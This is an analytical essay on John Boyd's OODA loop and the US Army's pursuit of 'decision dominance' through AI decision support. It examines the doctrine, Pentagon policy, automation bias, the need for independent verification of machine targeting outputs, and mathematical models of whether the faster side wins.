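# Decision Dominance and the OODA Loop in Military Adoption of AI

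## Boyd's decision loop and the terms of the debate

The OODA loop is a model of how people make decisions in a conflict. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, devised it in the 1970s. The letters stand for its four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot, a headquarters or a whole army repeats these steps while its opponent does the same. One of the main reasons for giving commanders artificial intelligence (AI) is the hope of going through the loop faster and better than the enemy, which the US Army calls decision dominance. This hope depends on two claims, that the faster side wins and that software makes a side faster. There is also a risk that an officer who acts on a machine's output saves time by not checking it.

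### From air combat to conflict in general

Boyd flew F-86 jets in the last months of the Korean War, then spent six years studying and teaching air tactics at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. With the mathematician Thomas Christie he developed Energy-Maneuverability theory, a method for calculating how well an aircraft can manoeuvre at each speed and altitude, and used it to compare American and Soviet fighters. The work influenced the design of the F-15 and the F-16. After retiring in 1975 he read a great deal of history and science and turned it into briefings, which he gave hundreds of times and kept rewriting. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides as Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), had seen nineteen versions. Boyd published almost none of this himself, which is one reason people still argue about what he meant.

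The origin of the loop is disputed. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) repeats the usual story that it came from Boyd's dogfighting experience in Korea. Boyd rejected that story in a note he wrote in the margin of a critic's paper, which *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) reproduces. He insisted that the loop came from anomalies in the development and flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. His energy diagrams had predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily. Boyd thought it won because it could switch more quickly from one manoeuvre to the next. He called such switches "fast transients", and he soon proposed that the same quality would help in war generally.

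Boyd laid the philosophical groundwork for the loop in "Destruction and Creation", a short 1976 essay that hardly mentions war. He argued that people act on mental concepts and must be able to replace them when reality changes. They do this by breaking several old concepts into parts and finding connections that join some of the parts into a new one. His favourite illustration was the snowmobile, a new machine built from pieces of older ones. The danger is that once a concept works, people stop looking for alternatives and only refine the one they have.

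Boyd borrowed three results from logic and physics to argue that such inward refinement must eventually fail. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof has to come from outside it. Werner Heisenberg showed that the product of the uncertainties in a particle's velocity and position cannot fall below a fixed limit, which Boyd wrote as ΔV × ΔQ > h/m, where h is Planck's constant and m is the particle's mass. Boyd took this to mean that an observer who is too close to the thing observed sees only confusion. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder grows in a closed system. These results apply to the minds of commanders only by analogy, but the practical lesson is that nobody can establish that a picture of the world is sound by working only inside that picture.

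"Patterns of Conflict", which Boyd drafted in 1977 and revised for a decade, applied these ideas to military history, from Sun Tzu to the German blitzkrieg and modern guerrillas. It grew from a ninety-minute talk to one of more than four hours. By then Boyd's aim had widened beyond speed to preserving a force's own ability to adapt while destroying the enemy's. He named variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative as the qualities such a force would need. He did not draw the loop until June 1995, in a five-slide briefing entitled "The Essence of Winning and Losing".

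### The four steps

Suppose a brigade headquarters is holding a river line at night, and one of its drones films eight trucks driving without lights towards a bridge. The footage is an observation, as are a patrol's radio report of engine noise and anything the headquarters learns from the results of its own earlier moves.

Orientation means making sense of what has been observed. The enemy has moved ammunition after dark all week and the road leads to its guns, so the staff take the trucks for a supply convoy. An officer who had served in the district might conclude from the same film that they belong to villagers who keep their lights off for fear of aircraft. The commander then decides whether to shell the road, send the patrol closer or wait. If the guns fire, that is the action, and the drone films the result, which starts the next round. The time from the first sighting to the first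 shell is the cycle time.

Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, on the model of scientific research. The comparison is helpful up to a point. A commander who shells the road is acting on the hypothesis that the trucks carry ammunition, and a large secondary explosion would support it. If the trucks carry families, the commander will learn that too, but no one can undo the attack and test a better hypothesis.

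Boyd thought orientation was by far the most important of the four steps because it influences the other three. In a lecture that Brown and Osinga transcribe, he explained why using the parlour game in which twenty people whisper a message round a circle. The message comes back changed, even though everybody tries to get it right, because each person stresses some things and drops others.

### The diagram of 1995

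Most briefings show the loop as a circle with four boxes and four arrows. According to Brown and Osinga, Boyd never drew that circle. His own diagram is much busier. A printing error cut off part of it in the 2018 edition of his slides, but Air University's *Errata* contain the complete drawing.

In Boyd's diagram, observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the effects of one's own interactions with the environment. It feeds into a large box for orientation, which contains five elements that influence one another: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis, the process of taking ideas apart and recombining them that Boyd described in his 1976 essay. Arrows then lead from orientation to decision and on to action. Both decision and action feed back to observation, so a staff can learn something from a plan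 before anybody carries it out.

Two further arrows matter most. Both start from orientation, and Boyd labelled them "implicit guidance and control". One goes back to observation, because what people already believe affects where they look. If the staff by the river expect an attack from the north, they will send their drones north and see little of what happens in the south, so they may miss evidence that would have corrected them.

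The other arrow goes straight from orientation to action, skipping the decision. A gun crew that comes under fire moves to its next position without weighing options because it has drilled the move many times. Boyd valued this highly. People who have trained together and share a picture of the situation can act together with few words, so a force can save time without making anyone think faster. But the force then relies heavily on that shared picture being right, since there is no separate decision step at which somebody might question it.

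The four-box circle leaves out both arrows and, with them, most of what Boyd said about orientation. It looks like a procedure that a staff could complete faster. Brown and Osinga report that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had adopted this simpler reading in long-term policy by 1996.

### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Boyd's best-known advice, from one of the first slides of "Patterns of Conflict", is that to win, a side should keep a faster tempo than its enemy or, preferably, get inside the enemy's loop. Simple arithmetic shows that getting inside the loop is harder than keeping a faster tempo.

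Suppose one side needs ten minutes to go from sighting to action and the other needs thirty. At midnight the slower side sees an enemy company at a crossroads, and its shells hit the crossroads at half past twelve. By then the company has had time for three cycles and may have left, attacked an outpost and moved off again. The slower staff now hear that the crossroads is empty and that a fight has broken out where they expected none. They will base their next decision on those reports, which are also going out of date.

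Boyd expected the main damage to be mental. An opponent in this position cannot form a picture that agrees with events, and so reacts too much or too little. A force can produce the same effect without speeding up at all, by lengthening the other side's cycle: with feints, with false signals, or by cutting the links between a headquarters and its units. Boyd also wanted the rhythm to be irregular, because a steady fast tempo is itself a pattern that an enemy can learn. And he did not want every part of an army to run at one speed. Higher headquarters deal with more events over a larger area, so in his scheme their slower rhythm contains the quick cycles of the units below. (Whether the faster side does in fact win is a separate matter, on which Boyd has had plenty of critics.)

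American defence writers still reason in these terms. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, apply the loop to AI-enabled contests over what people believe, and add that the surroundings keep changing while a staff works through its own cycle. An observation made at the start of the cycle may be out of date by the end, whatever the enemy does. But a staff that slows down to stay in step with events may miss the chance to act.

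### Where AI decision support enters

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data or recommends targets or plans for a person to accept or reject. This definition excludes weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. Raska, writing for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up, sorts the uses of technology by the steps of Boyd's loop and compares present practice with a projected future.

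| Step | At the river headquarters | Present technology, after Raska | Raska's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watching the drone film, hearing the patrol | Live feeds from satellites, drones, radar and electronic-warfare sensors | Sensing that predicts where to look |
| Orient | Working out what the trucks are | AI that merges sources and recognises patterns | Models that constantly update the situation and the enemy's likely behaviour |
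| Decide | Choosing to fire, wait or send the patrol | Decision aids and simulations, with some automation when time is short | Autonomous decisions with limited human oversight |
| Act | Ordering the guns to fire | Fast semi-automated systems such as missile defence | Machines that pass orders to machines under preset rules |

The last column mostly goes beyond decision support. In the column before it, the second entry matters most for Boyd's theory because software takes over part of the orientation, and the person at the screen may not notice. Such a system at the headquarters might draw a box round each truck, add the label "military cargo vehicle" with a confidence score, and propose a battery to engage the trucks. The label is an interpretation based on the examples from which the software learned to tell one truck from another, but to the officer on duty it looks like an observation.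 Raska warns that handing sense-making to opaque models trained on historical data may speed it up and still produce a "digital fog of war", in which several systems of uneven reliability reinterpret the same event until nobody is sure what happened.

### Approval, review and independent verification

Armies that use such systems commonly promise to keep a human in the loop. The phrase can refer to at least three activities, and people often confuse them.

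The first is approval, in which the officer on duty reads the proposal to shell the trucks and authorises it. This takes seconds and establishes who is responsible, but it may not add any information about the trucks.

An officer who reviews the proposal opens the image behind the label, reads the confidence score and compares the coordinates with the list of protected sites before authorising anything. This review can catch a mistake that is visible in the material, such as a truck labelled as a target despite the red cross on its roof, but not a mistake in the material itself. If the list of protected sites is out of date, and the software and the officer both rely on it, even a careful review will confirm the error.

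Independent verification means checking the output against evidence or reasoning that does not come from the machine or its database. The patrol could move to where it can see the road. An analyst could study new film without having seen the label, or someone could call a local official who knows whether a village is emptying. The number of people checking is a poor guide to independence, because five officers reading the same screen share one source. Target vetting, the military term for a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, may or may not be independent verification, depending on where the vetters get their evidence.

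Approval, review and verification take different amounts of time in Boyd's loop. Approval happens within the decision step. Review goes back to orientation, and verification usually goes back to observation, so it can take most of another cycle. Pressure to shorten the cycle therefore affects verification most. Yet verification adds the most of the three, because only it provides the test from outside the system that Boyd called for in his 1976 essay.

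People can also trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or missing what it did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice although it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An officer shows automation bias by shelling villagers because of the label "military cargo vehicle", or by overlooking a tank that the software left unmarked. An officer who rejects a correct warning that the trucks are civilian shows algorithm aversion. The rate at which officers overrule a system is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A low rate might reflect automation bias or a very accurate machine, and a high rate might reflect careful checking or distrust.

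## What Army doctrine and US policy documents ask for

The term "decision dominance" came into wide use in March 2021, before the Army had settled what it meant. US Army Cyber Command had used it the previous autumn to describe the purpose of a new concept called information advantage, but in March two generals applied it to the modernisation of the whole Army. General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, told an online conference that speed, range and "convergence" would give the Army decision dominance, which would in turn give it overmatch, or clear superiority over an enemy. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, McConville left the explanation to General John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, who spoke the next day.

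Murray gave speed, range and convergence two meanings each. Speed meant fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and fast thinking, in which an AI offers options and the commander makes a quicker, better-informed choice. Range meant hitting targets from further away and placing troops and supplies close to a likely war beforehand. Convergence meant joining the Army's systems with those of the other services on one data network and getting the Army and private companies to work together. Murray warned that decision dominance had only a "developing definition", which for the moment was a commander's ability to sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary.

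This is close to Boyd's loop with a fifth step, assessment, added at the end. It also makes McConville's formula partly circular, because quick decisions are both an ingredient (under "speed") and the result. Murray predicted that decision dominance would bring a significant advantage in any future battle, but the formula gives no independent reason to believe that prediction.

The reporter asked whether this sounded like Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Its backers had promised that commanders would "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively". Murray replied that in 2018 he had collected the Army's studies of that failure and several others. A major cause, he said, was that the Army had fixed its requirements before it understood the technologies, how long they would take to mature or how hard they would be to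 integrate. This time, he said, it would experiment before writing the requirements. This is a sensible answer about procurement, but the question was also about the promise, and better procurement does not show that the side with more information will reliably act first and win.

### The Chief of Staff's paper

The Army put Murray's definition in writing the same month. The US Army's *Army Multi-Domain Transformation* (2021), also known as Chief of Staff Paper #1, is a plan to rebuild the service by 2035 to fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace at once. Its glossary cites a source for many terms, usually a joint manual or an earlier Army pamphlet, but cites none for decision dominance. In the main text, the phrase also refers to a change in how the Army exercises command at every level, so it covers both a goal and the reform that is supposed to achieve it. When the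 paper came out, McConville repeated his formula in the US Army's *Army releases information paper on multi-domain transformation* (2021).

The paper describes a network that connects every sensor with the best available weapon and the right headquarters. Systems for intelligence, operations and fires (artillery, missiles and the like) exchange data automatically. AI is meant to "unburden" commanders and staffs of "time-intensive cognitive functions" so that they can concentrate on making faster and better decisions. Some of those functions are drudgery that people could give up without loss, such as sorting several hundred reports by time and place. But comparing a machine's label with a patrol's report also takes time and thought. The passage on AI does not distinguish between the two kinds of work, and an officer who is short of time could treat both as a burden.

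Assessment does add a check, but only after the guns have fired.

The Army's case for speed in the paper rests on the concern that China or Russia might seize an objective before American forces could arrive, presenting the United States with an accomplished fact. This problem is serious, but the delays involved are mostly weeks or months long. The paper concedes that technology alone cannot overcome the time needed to gather forces and move them across an ocean, and it proposes keeping more troops in the likely theatres of war. Faster decisions at a headquarters save minutes or hours, which helps troops already in the theatre but does little for a brigade still on its way.

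### Two manuals and two terms

Doctrine, the principles that the Army teaches its officers and uses to plan, took longer. In May 2021 an Army official named Hersey told C4ISRNET (2021), another trade publication, that doctrine writers "must address how a commander achieves decision dominance". The US Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), its main guide to large-scale combat, contains an instruction to create and exploit advantages "in pursuit of decision dominance". The US Army's *ADP 3-13 Information* (2023), its first manual devoted to information, defines information advantage rather than decision dominance. The three texts differ in what a force must do and how it must compare with the enemy.

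| Text | Term | What the force does | Compared with the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, Chief of Staff paper, March 2021 | Decision dominance | Senses, understands, decides, acts and assesses | Faster and more effectively |
| US Army, FM 3-0, October 2022 | Decision dominance | Makes decisions, counters information warfare, strengthens its own morale and will, affects enemy decisions | More effectively |
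| US Army, ADP 3-13, November 2023 | Information advantage | Understands the situation, makes decisions, influences how others behave | Holds the initiative |

The definition drops the word "faster" after 2021, but the next paragraph of FM 3-0 still gives the goal as understanding, deciding and acting faster and more effectively than the enemy. The change still matters because a force can meet the 2022 definition without a quicker staff, by raising its own morale or confusing the other side.

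Decision dominance does not appear to be a doctrinal term by the Army's own conventions. The list of new and modified terms at the front of FM 3-0 includes "convergence" and "relative advantage" but not decision dominance, and the glossary of ADP 3-13 has no entry for it. In announcing ADP 3-13, the Army called information advantage "a new term now defined in doctrine" (Stenson, 2023, *Army publishes first doctrinal manual dedicated to information*). It has not given decision dominance that status, but it has explained the slogan in print twice, once in a chief's paper and once, differently, in the body of a manual.

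The looseness has precedents. Since 1981 the Army has given its doctrine on information at least five other names, including command and control warfare, information warfare and information operations. The Army updated the 2022 edition of FM 3-0 in March 2025, according to the US Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*, whose title suggests that the Army now applies the word "dominance" to drones as well. The 2022 passages are therefore evidence of how the Army developed the idea, but an officer today would have to consult the newer edition.

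### What the manuals contain on quality and checking

FM 3-0 discusses speed more carefully than any of the other documents. The US Army manual describes decision dominance as "aspirational", temporary and always relative to a particular opponent, so absolute speed does not matter. A commander can get ahead by deceiving the enemy, or by disrupting the enemy's command while protecting his own. A small advantage can be decisive if he exploits it repeatedly. This is much closer to Boyd's ideas than the simple four-box diagram of the OODA loop is.

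The manual also warns commanders against acting just because they can. Sometimes the situation calls for waiting, and the aim is "meaningful" action, which need not be the quickest. But a decision counts as meaningful only if the resulting actions create an advantage over the enemy, so an officer cannot apply the test when making the decision. The test also doesn't require the officer's information to have been true. A battery that fired on the eight trucks without a second look would pass if it turned out to have hit ammunition.

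The manual's sections on reconnaissance contain better guidance on evidence. The Army expects an enemy to hide and deceive, and tells commanders to fight for information, accepting considerable risk if they must. The locations of enemy units may not reveal their intentions, so a commander may have to send a small force into contact to see how the enemy reacts, preferably after using sensors or unmanned systems. Units must also keep a paper version of the common operational picture, the shared display of forces and events, in case an enemy compromises the digital one. The paper version is intended only as a backup, but a clerk who updates it from radio reports might notice when it disagrees with the digital one.

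These practices would produce independent verification, but the Army did not make them a condition of decision dominance. The paragraphs on that subject set no minimum standard of evidence and include no guidance on what a commander should do when speed and certainty conflict.

The conflict is real, and the manual gives a good reason to hurry. Once an enemy detects a command post, its staff have only a few minutes to move far enough to escape the shells. Staff packing up under that threat cannot easily send a patrol to look at a road.

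The US Army's ADP 3-13 adds to the account of orientation by distinguishing data from information, which is data in context to which a "receiver" has assigned meaning. For example, a company commander sees an enemy platoon move into an assault position and takes it for the front of the main attack, while the battalion commander, who has reports from elsewhere, takes it for a feint. The receiver can also be an automated system, which assigns meaning through its programming and sometimes through machine learning. The manual therefore recognises that software interprets what it passes on. It also warns that an enemy can mislead such systems by corrupting their data or by presenting false sights and sounds. However, the same chapter defines bias in terms of people who filter information through their own experience and preferences, which does not describe an officer who trusts an automated system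 too much.

In an example from the manual, an American armoured battalion drove into western Baghdad on 5 April 2003 because its superiors did not know how strong the defences were. Its orders were to go north along Highway 8 and establish the enemy's "disposition, strength, and will to fight". Commanders accepted the danger because they thought their troops were much better than the Iraqis. Observation of this kind takes hours and puts soldiers at risk, which is one reason a high-confidence label on a screen is so attractive.

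### The phrase returns as a purchasing goal

Decision dominance next became the declared aim of a large programme, next-generation command and control (NGC2), which is the Army's effort to give its formations a unified network with common data and software. Lieutenant General Joe Ryan, the deputy chief of staff for operations, discussed decision dominance on 3 June 2025 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He called it "perhaps our greatest lethality advancement" and described it as part of the investment in NGC2, according to *Army Seeks 'Decision Dominance' Over Fast-Moving Enemy*, an article from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), a private body that supports the service.

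Ryan described a cycle in which commanders move their forces, assess the effects against what the adversary has done and then make the next decision. He said that executing this loop faster than the adversary was perhaps the most important way to put American forces in a position of advantage at the tactical, operational and even strategic level. His summary omits the qualifications in FM 3-0. Boyd would probably have objected to it too, since he wanted a slower rhythm at higher headquarters. A short speech cannot include every caveat, but contractors and junior officers learn from speeches like this one what their superiors value.

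The programme has moved quickly. In June 2026 the Army planned to link two divisions through NGC2 by the end of the year, with the defence company Anduril leading the work (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). Anduril had already run the prototype at the 4th Infantry Division. By August the Army considered the system ready to scale and promised quicker battlefield decisions and better communications under fire (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). In October it awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for NGC2 applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

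A better network could also make checking faster, for example by letting a staff officer who doubts a label call up independent evidence, such as a neighbouring unit's film of the same road, in twenty seconds. That benefit depends on what the applications do and on whether commanders leave time for the check. Training matters too, because an officer needs military fundamentals to notice when a machine's answer makes no sense. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes how the Army's Command and General Staff College combines these fundamentals with AI skills. The stated goal there is "cognitive overmatch", while the US Army's leaflet *Sensing & Counter-Sensing* (2025) gives the goal as "decision advantage". The Army seems to use all these phrases more or less interchangeably.

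### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, went further than the Army's manuals and directed the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He named seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing a kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result). Hegseth also wanted the military to use the newest commercial models within thirty days of their public release.

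The memorandum calls for speed in acquiring AI as well as in fighting with it. Hegseth included testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which officials should remove obstacles, and judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. Moving quickly has some advantages, since soldiers learn a tool's weaknesses by using it, and a model that spends two years in certification may be obsolete when it arrives. But a thirty-day schedule leaves users little time to discover where a new model fails, so they can hardly judge which of its outputs need a second look. The strategy therefore reduces some of the checking done before a model reaches the headquarters and increases the need for checking there.

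### Rules on human judgment

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many such weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

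Software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders the strike, does not meet that definition. Even where the directive applies, "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and an approval that takes a few seconds arguably involves some judgment.

The directive requires "verification and validation", which in engineering means testing a system before anyone relies on it. If a classifier passes its test by labeling 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, the officer by the river still does not know whether it has mislabeled tonight's trucks. Even the 95 percent figure might not apply there if the test used film from a different region, or from a war in which villagers drove with their lights on.

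The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses automation bias more directly than any other text discussed here. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree that they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, however, and the remedy in that clause is training. A trained officer may still have no second source, or no time to consult one.

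Binding rules have mostly addressed other issues. The UN talks in Geneva deal with autonomous weapons, so they largely leave out systems that only advise a human commander. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to notify it of waivers of Directive 3000.09, but this requirement does not oblige anyone to confirm what is in a building before a strike.

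### The Chinese comparison

Rivalry is the usual justification for accepting these risks. In the Chief of Staff paper, the US Army warned that Chinese and Russian forces aim to take away "friendly decision space" through sustained pressure. In FM 3-0, it assumed that adversaries pursue decision dominance of their own. Chinese military writers share much of this outlook. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and many Chinese theorists expect AI to shorten the cycle from observation to action. But in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found experts worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks, untrustworthy systems and the danger of escalation. Journal articles are an uncertain guide to what the Chinese armed forces will do, and their writers may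 exaggerate weaknesses to win funding. Still, the articles make it harder to assume that China will field fast, unchecked systems however many errors they make. If Chinese commanders hesitate for the same reasons as their American counterparts, the United States may have more time to check than talk of a race implies.

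## Theory: does the side with the faster decision cycle win?

The Army's manuals and the Pentagon's strategy largely take it for granted that deciding faster brings an advantage. An argument for that belief would go roughly as follows:

1. Each side's actions change the situation that the other side has to deal with.
2. The side with the shorter cycle therefore acts on fresher information, and its actions put the other side's information out of date.
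3. A side that keeps acting on old information makes poor decisions, becomes confused and in the end loses.
4. Haste does not damage the faster side's own decisions enough to cancel this gain.

The conclusion is that the faster side wins if other things, such as the size of the forces, are equal. Supporters of speed rarely state the premise about haste explicitly.

The premise about confusion comes from Boyd, who listed the stages in which a force can collapse, from uncertainty and doubt to panic and chaos. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, adds that even an enemy who gets no further than doubt will orient more slowly and make worse decisions. If so, a small lead could grow, because the slower side's cycle would lengthen as it fell further behind events.

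### Twelve cycles against four

In the crossroads example, one headquarters needed ten minutes to get from a sighting to an action, and the other needed thirty. In two hours, the faster one completes twelve cycles and the slower one four. The slower staff's picture of the situation goes out of date three times in every cycle. The faster side's apparently crushing advantage assumes that every action changes the situation and that every decision is sound.

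Artillery can change a situation within minutes, but moving troops takes longer. If the order goes to a battalion that needs an hour to get into position, a full cycle takes the faster side 70 minutes and the slower side 90. In two hours, they complete about 1.7 and 1.3 cycles respectively. The faster staff still decide three times as quickly, but their side completes only about 30 per cent more cycles.

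Results also take time to come in. If smoke hides the effect of a strike for twenty minutes, a staff that decides every ten minutes will order the next strike before it knows what the last one did. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, warns that a side can run through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with the adversary's, when waiting for the right moment would have been better.

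The assumption about sound decisions is easier to test with numbers. Suppose each side gains one point for a sound decision and loses one for an unsound one, and the slower staff use their extra twenty minutes to check and get 90 per cent of their decisions right. Their four decisions then earn 3.2 points on average. The faster staff score higher if they get more than about 63 per cent right, so under these assumptions they win unless haste makes their decisions much less accurate.

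But some mistakes do more harm than a success does good. If an unsound decision loses three points because the shells hit a village or a friendly patrol, the slower staff average 2.4 points, and the faster staff must be right 80 per cent of the time to match them. At 70 per cent the faster staff average minus 2.4, and each extra cycle lowers their expected score. The scoring is crude, since real decisions affect one another, but it shows that the value of speed depends on how much accuracy a staff gives up for it and how much harm its errors do.

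### A mathematical model of competing cycles

Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have built more careful models. Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, represented two rival organisations, Blue and Red, as groups of people who each go round and round a decision cycle. An angle θ marks where a person is in the cycle, and after a full turn the person starts observing again. The rate at which a member of Blue moves round the circle has three parts:

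dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − ζ Σₖ Aᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ − φ)

The first part, ω, is the speed at which the person would decide if left alone. The next part pulls the person, with strength σ, into step with the colleagues (j) linked to them in Blue's own network, B. The last part pulls the person, with strength ζ, towards a position ahead of the opponents (k) linked to them in network A, and φ is the lead Blue wants. Red has an equation of the same form.

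In this version being ahead was a goal in itself. Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, connected it to fighting. They started from the Lanchester equations, a century-old model in which each side loses strength in proportion to the other side's numbers and the lethality of its weapons, and multiplied lethality by two further factors:

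dR/dt = −κ × O × (1 + sin Δ)/2 × B

R and B are the strengths of Red and Blue, and κ is the physical lethality of Blue's weapons. O measures how closely Blue's members are synchronized, from 0 (spread evenly around the decision cycle) to 1 (all at the same point). Δ is Blue's average lead over Red in the cycle.

| Blue's lead, as a share of a cycle | Share of its full lethality that Blue can use | Share that Red can use |
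|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One eighth | 85% | 15% |
| One quarter | 100% | 0% |
| Three eighths | 85% | 15% |
| One half | 50% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 100% |

The advantage from a lead grows until the lead reaches a quarter of a cycle, then shrinks, and beyond half a cycle the lead becomes a disadvantage. Coordination matters as much as the lead. If Blue's members drift so far out of step that O falls to one half, even the best lead, a quarter of a cycle, lets Blue inflict only as much damage as a well-coordinated force with no lead, though Blue still suffers none in return.

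Blue also has to hold its lead, which it can do only if the two sides respond to each other strongly enough to offset the difference in their natural speeds. Otherwise the faster side keeps lapping the slower one. If each side ran at its natural speed, the headquarters with the ten-minute cycle would lap the other eight times in two hours. It would spend half of that time in favourable positions and half in unfavourable ones, and would gain nothing on average beyond the damage it did early in the first lap.

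One of the simulations showed that this early damage can be decisive. Ahern and colleagues set a Blue hierarchy of 21 decision-makers against a loosely organised Red network equal in size, strength and weapons. Red's members were naturally slightly faster. When both sides aimed for a quarter-cycle lead, neither could hold one, and Red won because it got ahead first. When Blue aimed for an eighth of a cycle and Red for a twelfth, the slower Blue won. Blue's steady lead was only about half of one per cent of a cycle, according to the formula, but this was enough between equal forces. In a further test, the two sides kept these aims, but casualties weakened each side's ability to keep track of the enemy. Blue stayed barely ahead for most of the fight but lost, because Red's better-connected network kept its members in step with one another.

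In other runs, a force that put too much effort into internal agreement became slow to respond to the enemy, and a force that could increase its firepower without limit always won in the end, however agile its opponent was. *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020) added a third population, Green, which might represent the civilians in a counter-insurgency. When Blue tried to get too far ahead of Red, Green ended up ahead of Blue.

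The researchers did not fit the model to any battle. The decline after a quarter of a cycle follows from their choice of a sine function, which treats a force three quarters of a cycle ahead as if it were a quarter behind. Kalloniatis and Zuparic defended this choice by arguing that a side which keeps lapping its rival is no longer responding to it, but a different function would give a different result. The model also assumes that decisions can be early or late but never wrong. Still, it refutes the idea that the advantage of speed follows from logic alone, because a faster natural rhythm does not guarantee victory in the model even though haste never reduces accuracy.

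### Fast in the wrong direction

Many of Boyd's defenders would agree, and they blame his popularisers for the cruder claim. In *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer and scholar, set out to correct the belief that victory goes to whoever completes the loop fastest. He had originally planned a critique. He recalled in Chicago Boyz's *My struggle with Boyd* that after writing 150 pages he could not find much fault with the full version of the loop, and that Boyd's work contained much more than rapid looping. In passages from the book quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), Osinga calls the emphasis on speed the first misconception about the loop.

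Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, uses a hypothetical in *Speed versus Quickness* to explain why orientation can matter more than speed. Side A spends months persuading side B, which has the faster loop, to expect an attack in the wrong place. When A attacks, B rushes there sooner than a slower opponent would, and its speed adds to the damage.

Spinney's historical example is the Normandy invasion of June 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton and faked its radio traffic to make the Germans expect a landing at the Pas-de-Calais. Because they were reading German codes, they could check whether the deception was working and adjust it. German units were quicker than Allied ones in local fighting, but Hitler and the high command held back armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. Six months later, the Germans planned their Ardennes offensive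 over secure telephone lines, and the attack completely surprised the Allies, who had come to depend on intercepted messages.

In the two-hour example, a false orientation makes all twelve decisions wrong for the same reason. Extra cycles help only if one of them brings in evidence that exposes the mistake. Advocates of speed can fairly reply that a faster side can find out sooner that it is wrong. Spinney allows that B might recover if A failed to press its advantage, and in Normandy the speed of German units helped many troops escape encirclement. But a faster side can correct its mistake only if somebody notices the contrary evidence, and the arrow from orientation back to observation in Boyd's own diagram explains why people often do not.

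Spinney defends the theory by concluding that A had the "quicker" loop because A controlled the pace of events. But if "quicker" means "in control", the claim that the quicker side wins is nearly true by definition, and no battle could disprove it. This definition also gives an army no reason to buy faster software. A procurement officer can measure the minutes between a sighting and a shot, but not this kind of quickness. Tremblay complains in *Shaping and Adapting*, a Marine Corps thesis, that training has also moved towards absolute speed and efficiency and away from relative speed and effectiveness.

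### The historical evidence

Stephen Robinson (2021) argues in *The Blind Strategist* that Boyd got his history wrong because he relied on fraudulent accounts of the Second World War by German veterans, who wanted to distance themselves from defeat and hide their part in war crimes. On this view, the veterans partly invented the lightning victories that impressed Boyd. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, also titled *The Blind Strategist*, Robinson also holds that American manoeuvre warfare was attrition in practice. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist* calls the book an important revisionist work and contrasts it with older, more effusive ones. Some of the effusiveness came from people who knew Boyd, and Brown's review, *Opportunity Lost*, describes the zealous friends his personality attracted.

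Boyd argued largely from cases, so if those cases are unreliable, his argument loses most of its support. But an idea can be true even if its author had bad reasons for it, so Robinson's charge does not show that speed is useless.

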